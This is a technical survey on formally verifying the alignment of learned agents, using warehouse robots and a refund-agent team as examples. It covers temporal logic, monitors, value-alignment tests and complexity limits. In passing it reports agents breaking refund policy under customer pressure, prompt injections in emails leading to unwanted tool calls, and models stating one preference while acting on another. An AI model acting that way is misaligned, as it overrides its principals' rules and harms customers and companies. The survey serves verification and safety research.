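# Verifying the alignment of learned components in multi-agent systems

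## Learned agents and the three ways of checking them

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that act in the same environment and affect each other's results, such as cars at a crossing or trading programs in a market. Programmers used to write the rules for such agents' behaviour by hand. Many agents now learn their behaviour through training, in which a procedure adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network until the network's outputs score well on examples or in simulated practice. Nobody writes down the resulting rules. A part of a system trained this way is a *learned component*. Verification means checking a system against a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Verifying a system's alignment means checking it against a precise statement of what the people responsible for it want, which includes much more than avoiding crashes.

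### Where the learned part sits

An agent's *policy* is the function that turns the agent's observations into actions. If o₁, …, oₜ are the observations so far, the policy π gives the next action, aₜ = π(o₁, …, oₜ), or a probability for each possible action if the policy is stochastic. Hand-coded agents also have policies, and designs differ in how much of π is learned. The next state of a shared environment depends on the combined actions of all the agents, so even a complete description of one agent's policy is not enough to predict what will happen to that agent.

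Some agents use learning only for perception. Kouvaros, in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, works with agents in which a neural network handles perception and coded rules choose the action. For example, the network classifies an image as "obstacle ahead", and an if-then rule applies the brake. Dennis, Farrell and Fisher (2023), in *Developing Multi-Agent Systems with Degrees of Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, give practical reasons for combining the two. Neural parts are fast and can handle large amounts of data but are opaque, while coded ("symbolic") parts are slower but can be inspected. In their sketch of an autonomous vehicle, learned parts do the sensing and low-level control, and a symbolic agent makes the decisions that a human driver used to make. Either could handle obstacle avoidance, depending on how urgent it is.

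In other agents, the network is the whole policy. It turns sensor readings into movements with no readable rule in between. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error with numerical rewards, often produces such policies.

Learned agents also include language-model agents. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, define a tool-calling agent as a large language model together with a list of tools that it can invoke by generating a call. Ordinary software extracts the call from the model's text, runs it, and appends the result to the text that the model reads next. The agent's observation is therefore the transcript so far, and its action is the next message or tool call. The policy is about as opaque as a policy can be, but the tools are conventional code, and the model can move money or change a record only by calling one.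 A checker can therefore read each call before it runs and see exactly what the agent is about to do.

### A junction and a refund desk

This section's example is a warehouse where robots carry shelves along aisles, and two aisles cross at a junction with room for one robot. Traditionally, a central planner would route all the robots. *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) cites the limited scalability of central planning as the reason to let each robot run its own learned policy instead. Amazon Robotics has already trained fleet-coordination models on the movements of hundreds of thousands of real warehouse robots (*DeepFleet*, 2025). In the example, each robot has a learned steering network that takes in its position, its heading and what its sensors detect of its neighbours, and outputs one of a few moves. RWARE, a simulated warehouse used as a research benchmark, allows five moves: wait, go forward,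 turn left, turn right, and pick up or put down a shelf.

The other example is office work. A retailer has a team of three language-model agents. One talks to the customer, another checks the request against company policy, and the third can call the refund tool. τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service cases that Kamath and colleagues used, has realistic rules for such a team. The agent must confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else, and a refund may go only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In one case, a simulated customer who paid by credit card asks for a refund to a PayPal account and is ready to complain if refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model when they ran the test in 2025, tried to make the PayPal refund although its instructions contained the rule. Kamath and colleagues measured 77.4% conformance to the policies for that model and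 83.7% for GPT-5, both without added safeguards. Newer models may well score higher, but the score would still cover only test cases. The benchmark also has a single agent doing the whole job. When three agents divide the job, a new failure becomes possible, in which each agent proceeds as if another had already made the check.

### The parts of a verification claim

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list three inputs to a formal verification: a model of the system S, a model of the environment E, and a property Φ. The output is a yes or a no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. In symbols close to those of *Trustworthy AI* (2020), the claim reads

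E, S ⊨ Φ

or, aloud, "in environment E, system S satisfies Φ". The property Φ is the *specification*: a precise statement of the behaviour that is required or forbidden.

For the junction, S contains the steering networks and the way the robots move. E contains the floor plan, the largest error the sensors can make, and whether people ever walk across the aisle. The contents of E are assumptions, and a yes holds only where they are true. The division between S and E is partly a choice. A claim about the whole fleet puts every robot into S, while a claim about one robot puts the others into E. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) treats language-model agents the same way, with the actions of other agents as part of the environment. But if a proof about the refund agent assumes that the policy-checking agent never errs, and that agent is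 itself a language model, the proof depends on an assumption nobody has proved.

The requirement "never two robots in the junction" does not mention a neural network. Seshia and colleagues recommend writing specifications this way, for the whole system. They argue that nobody knows how to write a full specification for a component that recognises pedestrians, but a minimum distance between the vehicle and any other object is easy to state for the vehicle as a whole. People make mistakes when they infer that a system is good because one of its components is. Information can get lost at each step from sensors through perception and planning to physical action, so, as Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) stress in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, strong results for one model do not establish that the assembled system behaves correctly. For example, a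 proof that a steering network brakes whenever its input shows a neighbour within two metres does not cover a neighbour that the sensor missed.

### Two formulas

Most requirements on agents concern the order of events, which *temporal logic* is a formal language for describing. Its most common form, linear temporal logic, adds four operators to "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨): X for "at the next step", F for "eventually", G for "always" and U for "until". Xiao and colleagues use a version for finite sequences, which suits a customer session because the session ends. The version for infinite sequences is better suited to a fleet that runs indefinitely.

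Let J₁ be true at every moment when robot 1 is in the junction, and J₂ likewise for robot 2. The requirement is

G ¬(J₁ ∧ J₂)

The formula means that robot 1 and robot 2 are never in the junction at the same time. A larger fleet needs one such formula for each pair of robots.

For the refund team, let Call(r) be true at a step where an agent calls the refund tool, and Call(c) at a step where an agent calls the policy check. In the notation of Xiao and colleagues, the requirement that a check comes before any refund is

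(¬Call(r) U Call(c)) ∨ G ¬Call(r)

In words, the formula is "Either there is no refund call until there has been a policy check, or there is never a refund call." The second half is necessary because "until" requires the check to eventually occur. Without the second half, a session in which a customer only wanted the opening hours would count as a violation.

Both formulas are safety properties in the logician's sense, which *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes as "something bad never happens". A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. For example, "every refund request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, written G(request → F answer), where the arrow means "implies". A safety violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone, whereas no finite stretch of behaviour can refute this liveness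 property, since the answer might still come. A specification needs both kinds, because robots can satisfy the junction rule by never moving.

### Proof, monitoring, testing

The three kinds of check differ in how many executions of the system they cover. Formal verification examines all possible executions, either one by one or many at a time using symbolic methods. Testing examines a finite number of them. Runtime verification, or monitoring, uses formal methods to check a concrete execution. *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) makes these distinctions, and they still hold for learned agents.

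To prove the junction rule, an engineer gives the verifier a mathematical model of both steering networks, the robots' motion and the sensor error. The verifier then searches for a combination of starting positions and permitted sensor errors that could bring both robots into the junction. If it rules out every combination, the proof covers every case in the model, including ones nobody would have thought to try. The proof does not cover a robot with worn brakes if the model assumes that all brakes are good.

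A monitor needs no model of the networks. It reads the robots' positions as they move and evaluates the formula on what has happened so far. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives such a monitor three possible verdicts: true, false and a question mark for "not yet decided". Without a model of how the robots behave, the verdict on the junction rule stays at the question mark while the robots comply, because they could still break the rule later, and turns false once both are inside. By then it is too late to prevent the violation, so useful monitors warn in advance, and some, called shields, block an action before it takes effect. Refunds are easier to check in advance, because a tool call is a line of text that software can inspect before any payment is made. The same checker can also run on recordings of old sessions, as Xiao and colleagues' does.

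Testing is the most familiar of the three methods. A tester runs the robots from a thousand starting positions and counts the collisions. One collision is enough to show that the system is unsafe, but a thousand runs without one are evidence only about those starting positions. Any conclusion about other positions requires an argument about how the tester chose the thousand.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verification algorithm as *sound* if every property it predicts to be true is true, and as *complete* if it predicts every true property to be true. Suppose a steering network never approaches the junction faster than 0.8 metres per second, and the requirement is to stay below 1. Given enough time, an exact method would prove that the network meets the requirement. A quicker method computes bounds that are sure to enclose the true speeds but may be loose. If the lowest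 upper bound it can compute is 1.1, it cannot confirm the requirement and returns what *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know". Such a verifier is sound but incomplete. Incomplete methods scale better, according to Kouvaros, so engineers tend to give up completeness when the network is large. Neither property of a verifier is worth much without the other, since even a program that answers "don't know" to everything is sound.

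### Safety properties and alignment properties

The junction formula is a narrow safety property because it excludes one particular accident. An *alignment property* is a specification meant to capture what else the people responsible want from the system. For the refund team, it would be something like "the team serves the customer's and the company's legitimate wishes". A team that turns down every request satisfies the refund formula but violates this property. Farrell and colleagues draw a similar distinction between avoiding collisions with pedestrians and politely letting people pass when that is culturally appropriate. They regard even defining such properties as a challenge.

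Some specifications fall in between. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses RWARE, where the simulator resolves collisions, and adds a rule about giving way. An unloaded robot breaks the rule if it is in the cell directly ahead of a robot carrying a requested shelf and is still in the way after all the robots have moved. The rule covers a small part of what a warehouse operator wants, and a program can check it because it is defined by which cells the robots occupy and what they are carrying.

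An agent can serve people's wishes while breaking the written rules, or follow the rules and do something the user did not want. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded customer-service sessions of Claude 3.7, an older model. In 97 to 99% of the sessions that had ended with the right database entries, the model had written to the user and called a tool in the same turn, which company policy forbids but few customers would mind. The researchers also replayed attacks in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or search result that the agent reads. Of the attacks that got past their checker, 18% led the agent to make a tool call that the user had not wanted, even though every value in it was legitimate.

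Most published results concern narrow safety. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of language-model agents. It classifies only one, Constitutional AI, as alignment-based specification, and that method trains a model on a written list of principles and involves no formula. The count is rough, since a repeat of the search found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed. Results in robotics also seem to concern narrow safety. Zheng and colleagues cite an emergency braking system as their precedent for a verified neural controller in a closed loop, and Farrell and colleagues include a case study that monitors the distance between a gantry robot and a human worker.

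Four difficulties stand in the way of anything more ambitious. The first is specification, because somebody has to turn "legitimate wishes" into a statement that a program can check. The second is computation. The number of states to examine grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the agents, and neural networks make this worse because their inputs are continuous. The third is interaction, since agents that each behave well can fail together. Four robots that arrive at a crossing from four sides, each proven to give way to the robot on its right, will wait there forever. The fourth is that the environment may be open. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the variables needed to model the surroundings of a car in rush-hour traffic, and a model loose enough to allow for everything produces so many false alarms that the verification becomes useless.

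## Turning "aligned" into a property that can be checked

A verifier needs a property written as a formula. No program can search for violations of "the team serves the customer's and the company's legitimate wishes", because two people could watch the same customer session and disagree about whether it violated that sentence. Some researchers have tried to define alignment itself mathematically, while others formalise particular rules instead.

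### Alignment as a shortfall in value

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, describe what a person wants by a reward function R, which gives every state of the world a number. The value of a policy π in a state s, written V^π(s), is the total reward that an agent following π can expect to collect from s onwards, with later rewards counting for less. V*(s) is the value of the best possible policy from the same state. Both use the person's reward, whatever the agent itself is pursuing. The policy is *ε-value aligned* if

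V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

If ε is zero, the agent is exactly aligned and the person loses nothing from its behaviour. This definition is demanding because it applies to every state. A warehouse robot that works perfectly except in one corner of the floor doesn't meet it, even if it rarely goes there.

Computing V^π for each new robot would be slow, so Brown and colleagues want a short list of questions that works for any robot. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of the state, such as whether the robot is blocking an aisle, and w records how much the person cares about each. The robot has its own weights, w′, and always acts to maximise its own reward.

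Now take any state s, an action a that is among the best for the person, and an action b that is not. Let Φ(s,a) be the discounted total of each feature if the robot takes a and then follows the person's best policy. The robot's weights rank a above b if

w′ · (Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,b)) > 0

A finite world has finitely many such choices, so stacking the differences as the rows of a matrix Δ combines all the conditions into one, Δw′ > 0. Brown and colleagues prove that any robot that meets this condition is exactly aligned. The inequality is strict to rule out a robot whose weights are all zero, which is indifferent between all policies, including terrible ones. An aligned robot can also fail the test. Suppose two routes are equally good for the person, and the robot always takes the first but ranks the second below some bad route. The robot is aligned because it always takes a best route, but it fails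 because one entry of Δw′ is negative.

The number of questions needed depends on what the tester may ask. If the tester can read the weights directly, one question is enough. If the robot reports its reward for chosen states, the tester needs at most k answers, because k independent linear equations determine k weights. The tester can also ask which of two routes the robot prefers, and each answer gives one inequality on w′. In a small grid world from Brown and colleagues, with a goal worth 50, ordinary cells worth −1 and water worth −50, two such comparisons are enough. The first establishes that the robot prefers reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary cells, and the second that it prefers crossing ordinary cells to crossing water. A robot with weights twice the person's gives the same answers and correctly passes, because doubling all rewards does not change which route is best.

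This works only under strong assumptions:

- The tester knows the person's reward function, and it is linear in the features.
- The robot uses the same features as the person.
- The robot maximises its own reward without error, and its answers reflect the reward it acts on.
- The tester knows how the world responds to actions, since Φ depends on it.

Brown and colleagues point out that the features can be arbitrarily complex, even the outputs of a neural network, so linearity is less restrictive than it seems. The third assumption looks harder to meet for language-model agents, which can state one preference and act on another. If the tester can only observe actions, exact verification is impossible even in principle, because a randomized policy may choose well when tested and badly the next time. If the tester can instead build any environment and see the robot's entire optimal policy in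 it, two well-chosen environments are enough to determine whether the robot is ε-aligned in every environment with the same states and reward.

Most people cannot write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from preferences between pairs of trajectories in a driving simulator. When the preferences came from a simulated person whose reward was known exactly, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. The only one of these experiments to use real human preferences was a pilot, which produced a test that was 72% accurate.

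### Whose wishes, and when

The definition above takes R as given, but Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that human intentions and values do not supply an R. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word can mean an explicit instruction, the broader goal behind it, the consequence a person expected, or an outcome the person would have endorsed. A customer who asks for a refund to PayPal has given an instruction, but their goal may just be to get the money back quickly. The agent's aims are no easier to observe. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that behavioural tests are informative only about the situations they cover.

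Judging a system by its results does not help determine whether it is aligned, because the verdict can change even if the system has not. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system was aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later did severe harm, a criterion based on outcomes would relabel the system as misaligned. Courts face the same problem in negligence cases, and they judge an action by what the person could have known beforehand.

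Values also conflict and change. Großmann adds that AI systems may change them, which he calls *performative target shift*. For example, a retailer's agents might push store credit so persistently that customers come to expect it. The agents would then appear well aligned in a survey of customers' preferences because they had changed those preferences.

Großmann's remedy for hindsight is to fix the target in advance, which writing a specification does. Shifting values are harder for verification to handle. As values change, a proof about last year's R remains mathematically valid but loses its relevance, and nothing in the proof indicates when that has happened.

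Having several agents adds two more choices. One is whose reward to use. The refund team's policy could be within ε of the best one for the company but very far from the best one for the customer. A weighted sum of the two rewards gives a single R, but somebody has to choose the weights. Großmann cites impossibility results from voting theory, according to which no single objective satisfies every reasonable demand.

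The other choice is whether the property belongs to each agent or to the group, and it arises even when everyone agrees on R. Suppose two robots meet in a wide aisle. The outcome is worth 2 if both keep right and pass quickly, 1 if both keep left, where the floor is rough, and pass slowly, and 0 if they choose conflicting sides and block each other. If both keep left, each is exactly aligned given the other's policy, because neither can do better by changing sides alone, but as a group they fall short by 1. A specification for a fleet therefore has to state whether ε limits each robot's shortfall with the others' policies held fixed or the shortfall of all their policies together.

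*Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment should be a property of the group. It proposes guaranteeing "agreement", meaning coherent behaviour and shared interpretations across the system. In one of its examples, several vehicles receive the alert "slow down due to road conditions" and each interprets it differently. Every vehicle might still pass a test of whether it obeyed the alert as it understood it. However, this is a position paper, and its notion of "agreement" is not yet precise enough to write as a formula.

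One of the two main replies to this comes from Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, who accept that people's values differ and propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values, but objects that people must then agree on what makes a process fair. A fair process is also likely to produce principles in ordinary prose, which somebody still has to formalise before a verifier can use them.

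The more modest reply is to choose a narrower target. Großmann grants that people can specify such targets, for example by restricting an agent to approved actions. A company's written rules are also targets of this kind. A verifier can check that refunds go where the rules permit without settling what customers ultimately value, but the resulting proof covers only the rules.

### A refund rule, translated twice

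Even a simple rule can go wrong on its way into logic. Take the τ-bench rule about where refunds may go. Let Refund be true at a step where the refund tool pays out money. Let Orig be true if the money goes to the payment method that the customer used for that order, and Gift if it goes to a gift card already on the customer's account. The rule becomes

G (Refund → (Orig ∨ Gift))

or, in words, "whenever the tool pays a refund, the money goes to the original payment method or to an existing gift card."

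Now suppose that the translator, human or machine, looks for "payment method" in the retailer's database and finds a list of the methods saved on each customer's account. The translator defines OnFile as "the destination is on that list" and writes

G (Refund → (OnFile ∨ Gift))

The formula is well formed and reads like the rule. The two versions disagree in one kind of case:

| Where the refund goes | Correct formula | Mistranslation |
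|---|---|---|
| The credit card that paid for the order | allowed | allowed |
| A gift card already on the account | allowed | allowed |
| A PayPal account on file, for an order paid by credit card | forbidden | allowed |
| A PayPal account that is not on file | forbidden | forbidden |

Suppose also that the refund tool rejects any destination not saved on the customer's account. The second formula then holds in every run, whatever the language models do, and a sound verifier will prove it. But the customer who paid by credit card and insists on PayPal can still get the forbidden refund if the PayPal account is saved.

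Formulas that are stricter than the rule are easier to catch than lax ones, because the verifier returns a counterexample and a reviewer finds that it is a proper refund. A lax formula produces no counterexample, so nobody has a reason to recheck it.

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote et al., 2026) limits how much a person has to read. It prompts a language model to extract the rules from a company's policy and write a checking program for each. In the most rigorous version, the model first writes the rules as a formal specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, then writes the programs, and then proves that each program gives the right verdict on its rule in every case. A person needs to inspect only the specification. This removes a class of programming errors, but it would not catch the OnFile mistake, because the model would prove that its program correctly checks the wrong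 rule. Bhat and colleagues also note that policies contain instructions that are hard to check reliably with any program, such as "prioritize customer satisfaction".

### How often translations are right

The best-known measurements come from automated planning. A planning problem lists some objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that should hold at the end. A program called a planner then searches for actions that lead from the starting facts to the goal. These problems are usually written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. They specify goals rather than safety rules, but translating them from English raises the same difficulty, and a program can check the translation's meaning as well as its grammar.

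*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) checks whether two planning problems are equivalent by turning each into a graph with a node for every object and every fact. It adds any facts that the goal implies but does not list, then looks for a way to match the objects so that the two graphs are identical. Two problems with different wording can therefore count as the same. A problem whose goal is two towers does not count as a translation of "stack all the blocks in one tower", even though a planner could solve it.

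Of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were grammatical and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. The best model that Zuo and colleagues trained for the task, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, got 34.2% correct. Part of the low accuracy was a matter of convention, since the models kept declaring types for objects in domains that have no types. Accuracy rose a good deal when Zuo and colleagues ignored that error.

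Those figures are now out of date. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer models on samples of 60 Planetarium problems, with each model allowed up to two rounds of repair. GPT-5.5 got 93% right, or 98% with one worked example in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them right with or without the example, and 97 to 98% before any repairs. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, got 27% without the example and 42% with it. The samples are small, but the improvement since GPT-4o is much too large to be sampling error.

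The results are less clear for problems that involve quantities and durations. Rosa and colleagues' automatic checks accepted 93 to 100% of the two strong models' translations, but only 7 to 25% matched the reference translation. A match must have the same objects, facts and quantity to optimise, though names can differ, so many of the mismatches may be faithful translations in another form. Asking a language model which ones are faithful is not enough. When Rosa and colleagues judged 24 translations by hand, their language-model critic agreed with them on 13, and 3 of the 12 translations it had accepted were unfaithful.

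Benchmark descriptions also tend to be tidier than what people write. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of their company, most of whom had no experience of PDDL. Six models from 2025 handled 92 to 96% of the goals correctly. Half of the goals were impossible to express with the vocabulary provided, and the right answer was to say so, but each model produced a formula for between two and four of these 45. That rate is low, but the error is worrying for anyone who hopes to formalise alignment, because a goal like "serve the customer's legitimate wishes" may also be impossible to express in the available vocabulary.

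There is less evidence for temporal logic, the language of the refund rule. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 15 requirements from real software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times. Most of the results were good, but the models repeatedly failed on two requirements. Small models do much worse. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines a small model with software that enforces the grammar of the logic and supplies relevant examples. With Mistral-7B, this raised the share of well-formed formulas from 10% to 92.8%, but the share of correct formulas reached only 38.5%.

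Human help makes translation much more accurate. Dantas and colleagues report that one temporal-logic translator was right 44.4% of the time by itself and 86.11% when a person could resolve ambiguities. But the person has to recognize when a formula is wrong, and Newcomb and Ochoa point out that this is difficult without training in logic. They had each model explain which phrase of the requirement corresponded to which part of the formula. Still, an explanation of the second refund formula might well give "payment method" as the meaning of OnFile, and a busy manager would probably accept it.

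### Letting a network define the concept

Orig and Gift are easy to define because a database contains the answers, but many requirements depend on concepts that nobody can define exactly. For example, a car should slow down at a stop sign, but stating this as a condition on camera images would require describing every arrangement of pixels that shows one. Neural networks are used to recognise stop signs because nobody can write that description.

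Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose using a second network as the definition. Let f be the network that drives the car and x an image from its camera. A *specification network* g, trained only to recognise stop signs, answers yes or no. The requirement becomes

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

Both f and g are mathematical functions, so a verifier can search for an image on which g outputs yes and f outputs any action other than decelerating. Xie and colleagues built a prototype on an existing neural network verifier and used it on networks that classify traffic signs and handwritten digits.

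A proof of this formula establishes that the car brakes for everything g recognises as a stop sign. That covers every real stop sign only if g recognises them all. If g misses a sign half covered in snow, the proof does not apply to that sign, and if g always outputs "no", the formula is true of any car. If f and g were trained on the same pictures, they are likely to miss the same signs, so the proof can succeed even though the car doesn't brake for those signs. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture, and suggest that regulators could one day supply approved specification networks. Different data makes f and g less likely to miss the same signs, but the only way to find out how many signs g misses is to test it on labelled images, so the link between the proof and real stop signs is statistical.

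Similarly, for text, *PolicyGuard* (2026) translates an organisation's policies into logical formulas and has a language model answer a true-or-false question about a document for each basic statement in them. The formulas and answers together determine whether the document complies. The refund team would need the same arrangement for a rule such as "pay no refund until the customer has agreed to the amount". The order of events is easy to write in temporal logic, but a model has to read the conversation and decide whether "fine, whatever" counts as agreement.

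## What computability and complexity theory rule out

Suppose somebody has correctly translated the refund rule into a formula to check. Computability theory studies which questions a computer can answer, and complexity theory studies how much time and memory the answers take. Several authors cite theorems from these fields as proof that nobody can verify alignment. The theorems are mostly sound, but each covers a particular class of systems, and the dispute is largely about whether real AI systems belong to that class.

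### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is *undecidable*. No program can take any program M and any input i and always answer correctly whether M eventually stops when run on i. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every non-trivial property of a program's input-output behaviour. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. For any such property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

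*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to alignment by assuming a judge function that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. A program is aligned if the judge returns true for its output on every input. Some programs pass and others fail, so the property is non-trivial and the theorem applies.

The proof shows that a verifier for alignment would also solve the halting problem. Suppose that V can decide, for any refund agent, whether the agent obeys the refund rule. To find out whether M halts on i, write a new agent that does the following:

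1. When a customer writes, run M on i and wait for it to finish.
2. Then pay a refund to an account that the rule forbids.

If M halts, the agent breaks the rule. If M never halts, the agent never reaches the second step, so it pays nobody and obeys the rule. Checking the agent with V would therefore determine whether M halts on i, which no program can do for every M and i, so V cannot exist. An agent can violate some requirements, such as answering every customer, by doing nothing. For these, the second step becomes "behave perfectly", and the agent is aligned only if M halts. Melo and colleagues sketch this second version.

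Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published a related result in 2021. As Großmann reports it, no procedure can always decide at run time whether an action by a sufficiently expressive system will cause harm. The question concerns one action instead of every possible input, but it is still undecidable because the action may be to run a program, and deciding whether that program ever reaches a harmful instruction is the halting problem again.

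These proofs apply only if V must work for every program and programs can have unlimited memory, because M may use any amount. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts that deployed language models do not meet the second condition, since they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. Proofs that transformers can carry out any computation concern idealised versions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025), for example, uses a model that handles arbitrarily long inputs by scaling its attention scores with the logarithm of the input's length. An agent that can write files has more memory than its context window provides, but its disk space is also finite.

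### Decidable but expensive

If a system has finite memory and finitely many possible inputs, a program can in principle check every case. Complexity theory classifies such problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem.

| Class | What a computer needs |
|---|---|
| P | Time that grows no faster than some power of the size |
| NP | That much time to check a proposed "yes" answer, though finding one may take far longer |
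| PSPACE | Memory that grows no faster than some power of the size, with no limit on time |
| NEXP (or NExpTime) | Exponential time to check a proposed "yes" answer |
| EXPSPACE | Exponential memory |

Each class includes the ones above it. A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. In coNP and coNExpTime, "no" answers are the easily checked ones, which suits verification, where a "no" comes with a counterexample.

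A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs max(0, sum). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that, for a network of these neurons, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits. A verifier for the steering network has to solve this problem when it looks for a sensor reading that leads to a forbidden speed.

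The proof encodes logic puzzles in neurons. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, the solver must set some true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list comes out true, where a clause has the form "a or b or not c". Every known algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Let each variable be an input to the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not c" is then 1 − c, and one ReLU neuron computes the whole clause:

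y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If all three parts are false, the sum in the inner brackets is 0, the neuron outputs 1, and y is 0. If at least one part is true, the sum is at least 1, so the neuron's input is zero or negative, it outputs 0, and y is 1. The network adds up the y values of all n clauses, and the total reaches n only if every clause is true. A fast verifier that could always tell whether the total stays below n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

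Real inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the proof needs a way to exclude those values. The formula that Katz and colleagues print fails to exclude 0.5. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal zero fixes this, because the expression is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Sälzer and Lange showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), adds a size bound that was missing from an earlier proof. Without such a bound, a counterexample might consist of numbers too long to check quickly.

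People have verified neural networks even though the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons, which can be on or off in up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The usual way to avoid trying every combination is now branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases only where necessary.

Transformers can be much harder to verify. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether a simplified type of transformer accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete. These transformers use *unique hard attention*, in which each position draws only on the position with the highest score instead of a weighted mixture. If "accept" stands for "make a forbidden tool call", the verifier must solve this same problem to determine whether any input can trigger such a call.

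The difficulty arises because a small transformer can check a long count. In one example from Bergsträßer and colleagues, the input consists of blocks that each start with four binary digits, and these must count from 0000 to 1111. The transformer only has to compare each block with the previous one and check that the number has gone up by one, yet the shortest accepted input is sixteen blocks long. By stacking such sequences in rows and comparing each row with the one before, they build transformers whose size is polynomial in n but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

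No customer will send a message of that length, and no model with a fixed context window could process it. The theorem rules out an efficient general method for inputs of any length, but it has much weaker implications for inputs within a window of a million tokens. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode large counters and may take less computation to verify. In one example they already have, certain restrictions on which positions a layer can attend to, and on how it breaks ties, lower the problem's complexity to NEXP.

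### Agents that act repeatedly

An agent's action changes what it observes next, so a verifier must follow the loop between agent and environment. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) study systems in which a ReLU network chooses an action and the environment then moves to one of several possible next states. They prove that it is undecidable whether such a system must eventually reach a state of a given kind, even if the environment is deterministic.

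No algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent and its environment will reach a certain state, because the states are real numbers, which can have unlimited digits. The number 0.201 can store the symbols 2, 0 and 1. Multiplying it by ten and subtracting 2 removes the first symbol, and dividing it by ten and adding 0.1 puts a 1 in front. Two such numbers can hold the memory tape of a Turing machine, one for each side of the position it is reading. Checking whether the system reaches a certain state can then amount to checking whether the machine halts. The computation can take place entirely in the environment while the agent does nothing, or entirely in the agent's network.

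A warehouse robot stores its position with a finite number of digits, so the proof does not apply to the physical robot, but it does apply to verification tools that model positions as real numbers. Such a tool cannot guarantee a correct answer to every question about how the system behaves over an unlimited running time.

The problem becomes decidable when it is limited to k steps. Akintunde and colleagues use a temporal logic that distinguishes "on some path" from "on every path", and show that checking its bounded formulas is PSPACE-hard and in coNExpTime. Bounded safety is easier to check. One starting state and one path are enough to refute "no forbidden state within k steps", and the problem is coNP-complete, the same as proving a property of a single network. The number of paths still grows quickly. In their aircraft example, the pilot has three possible responses each second, which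 makes 729 paths after six seconds.

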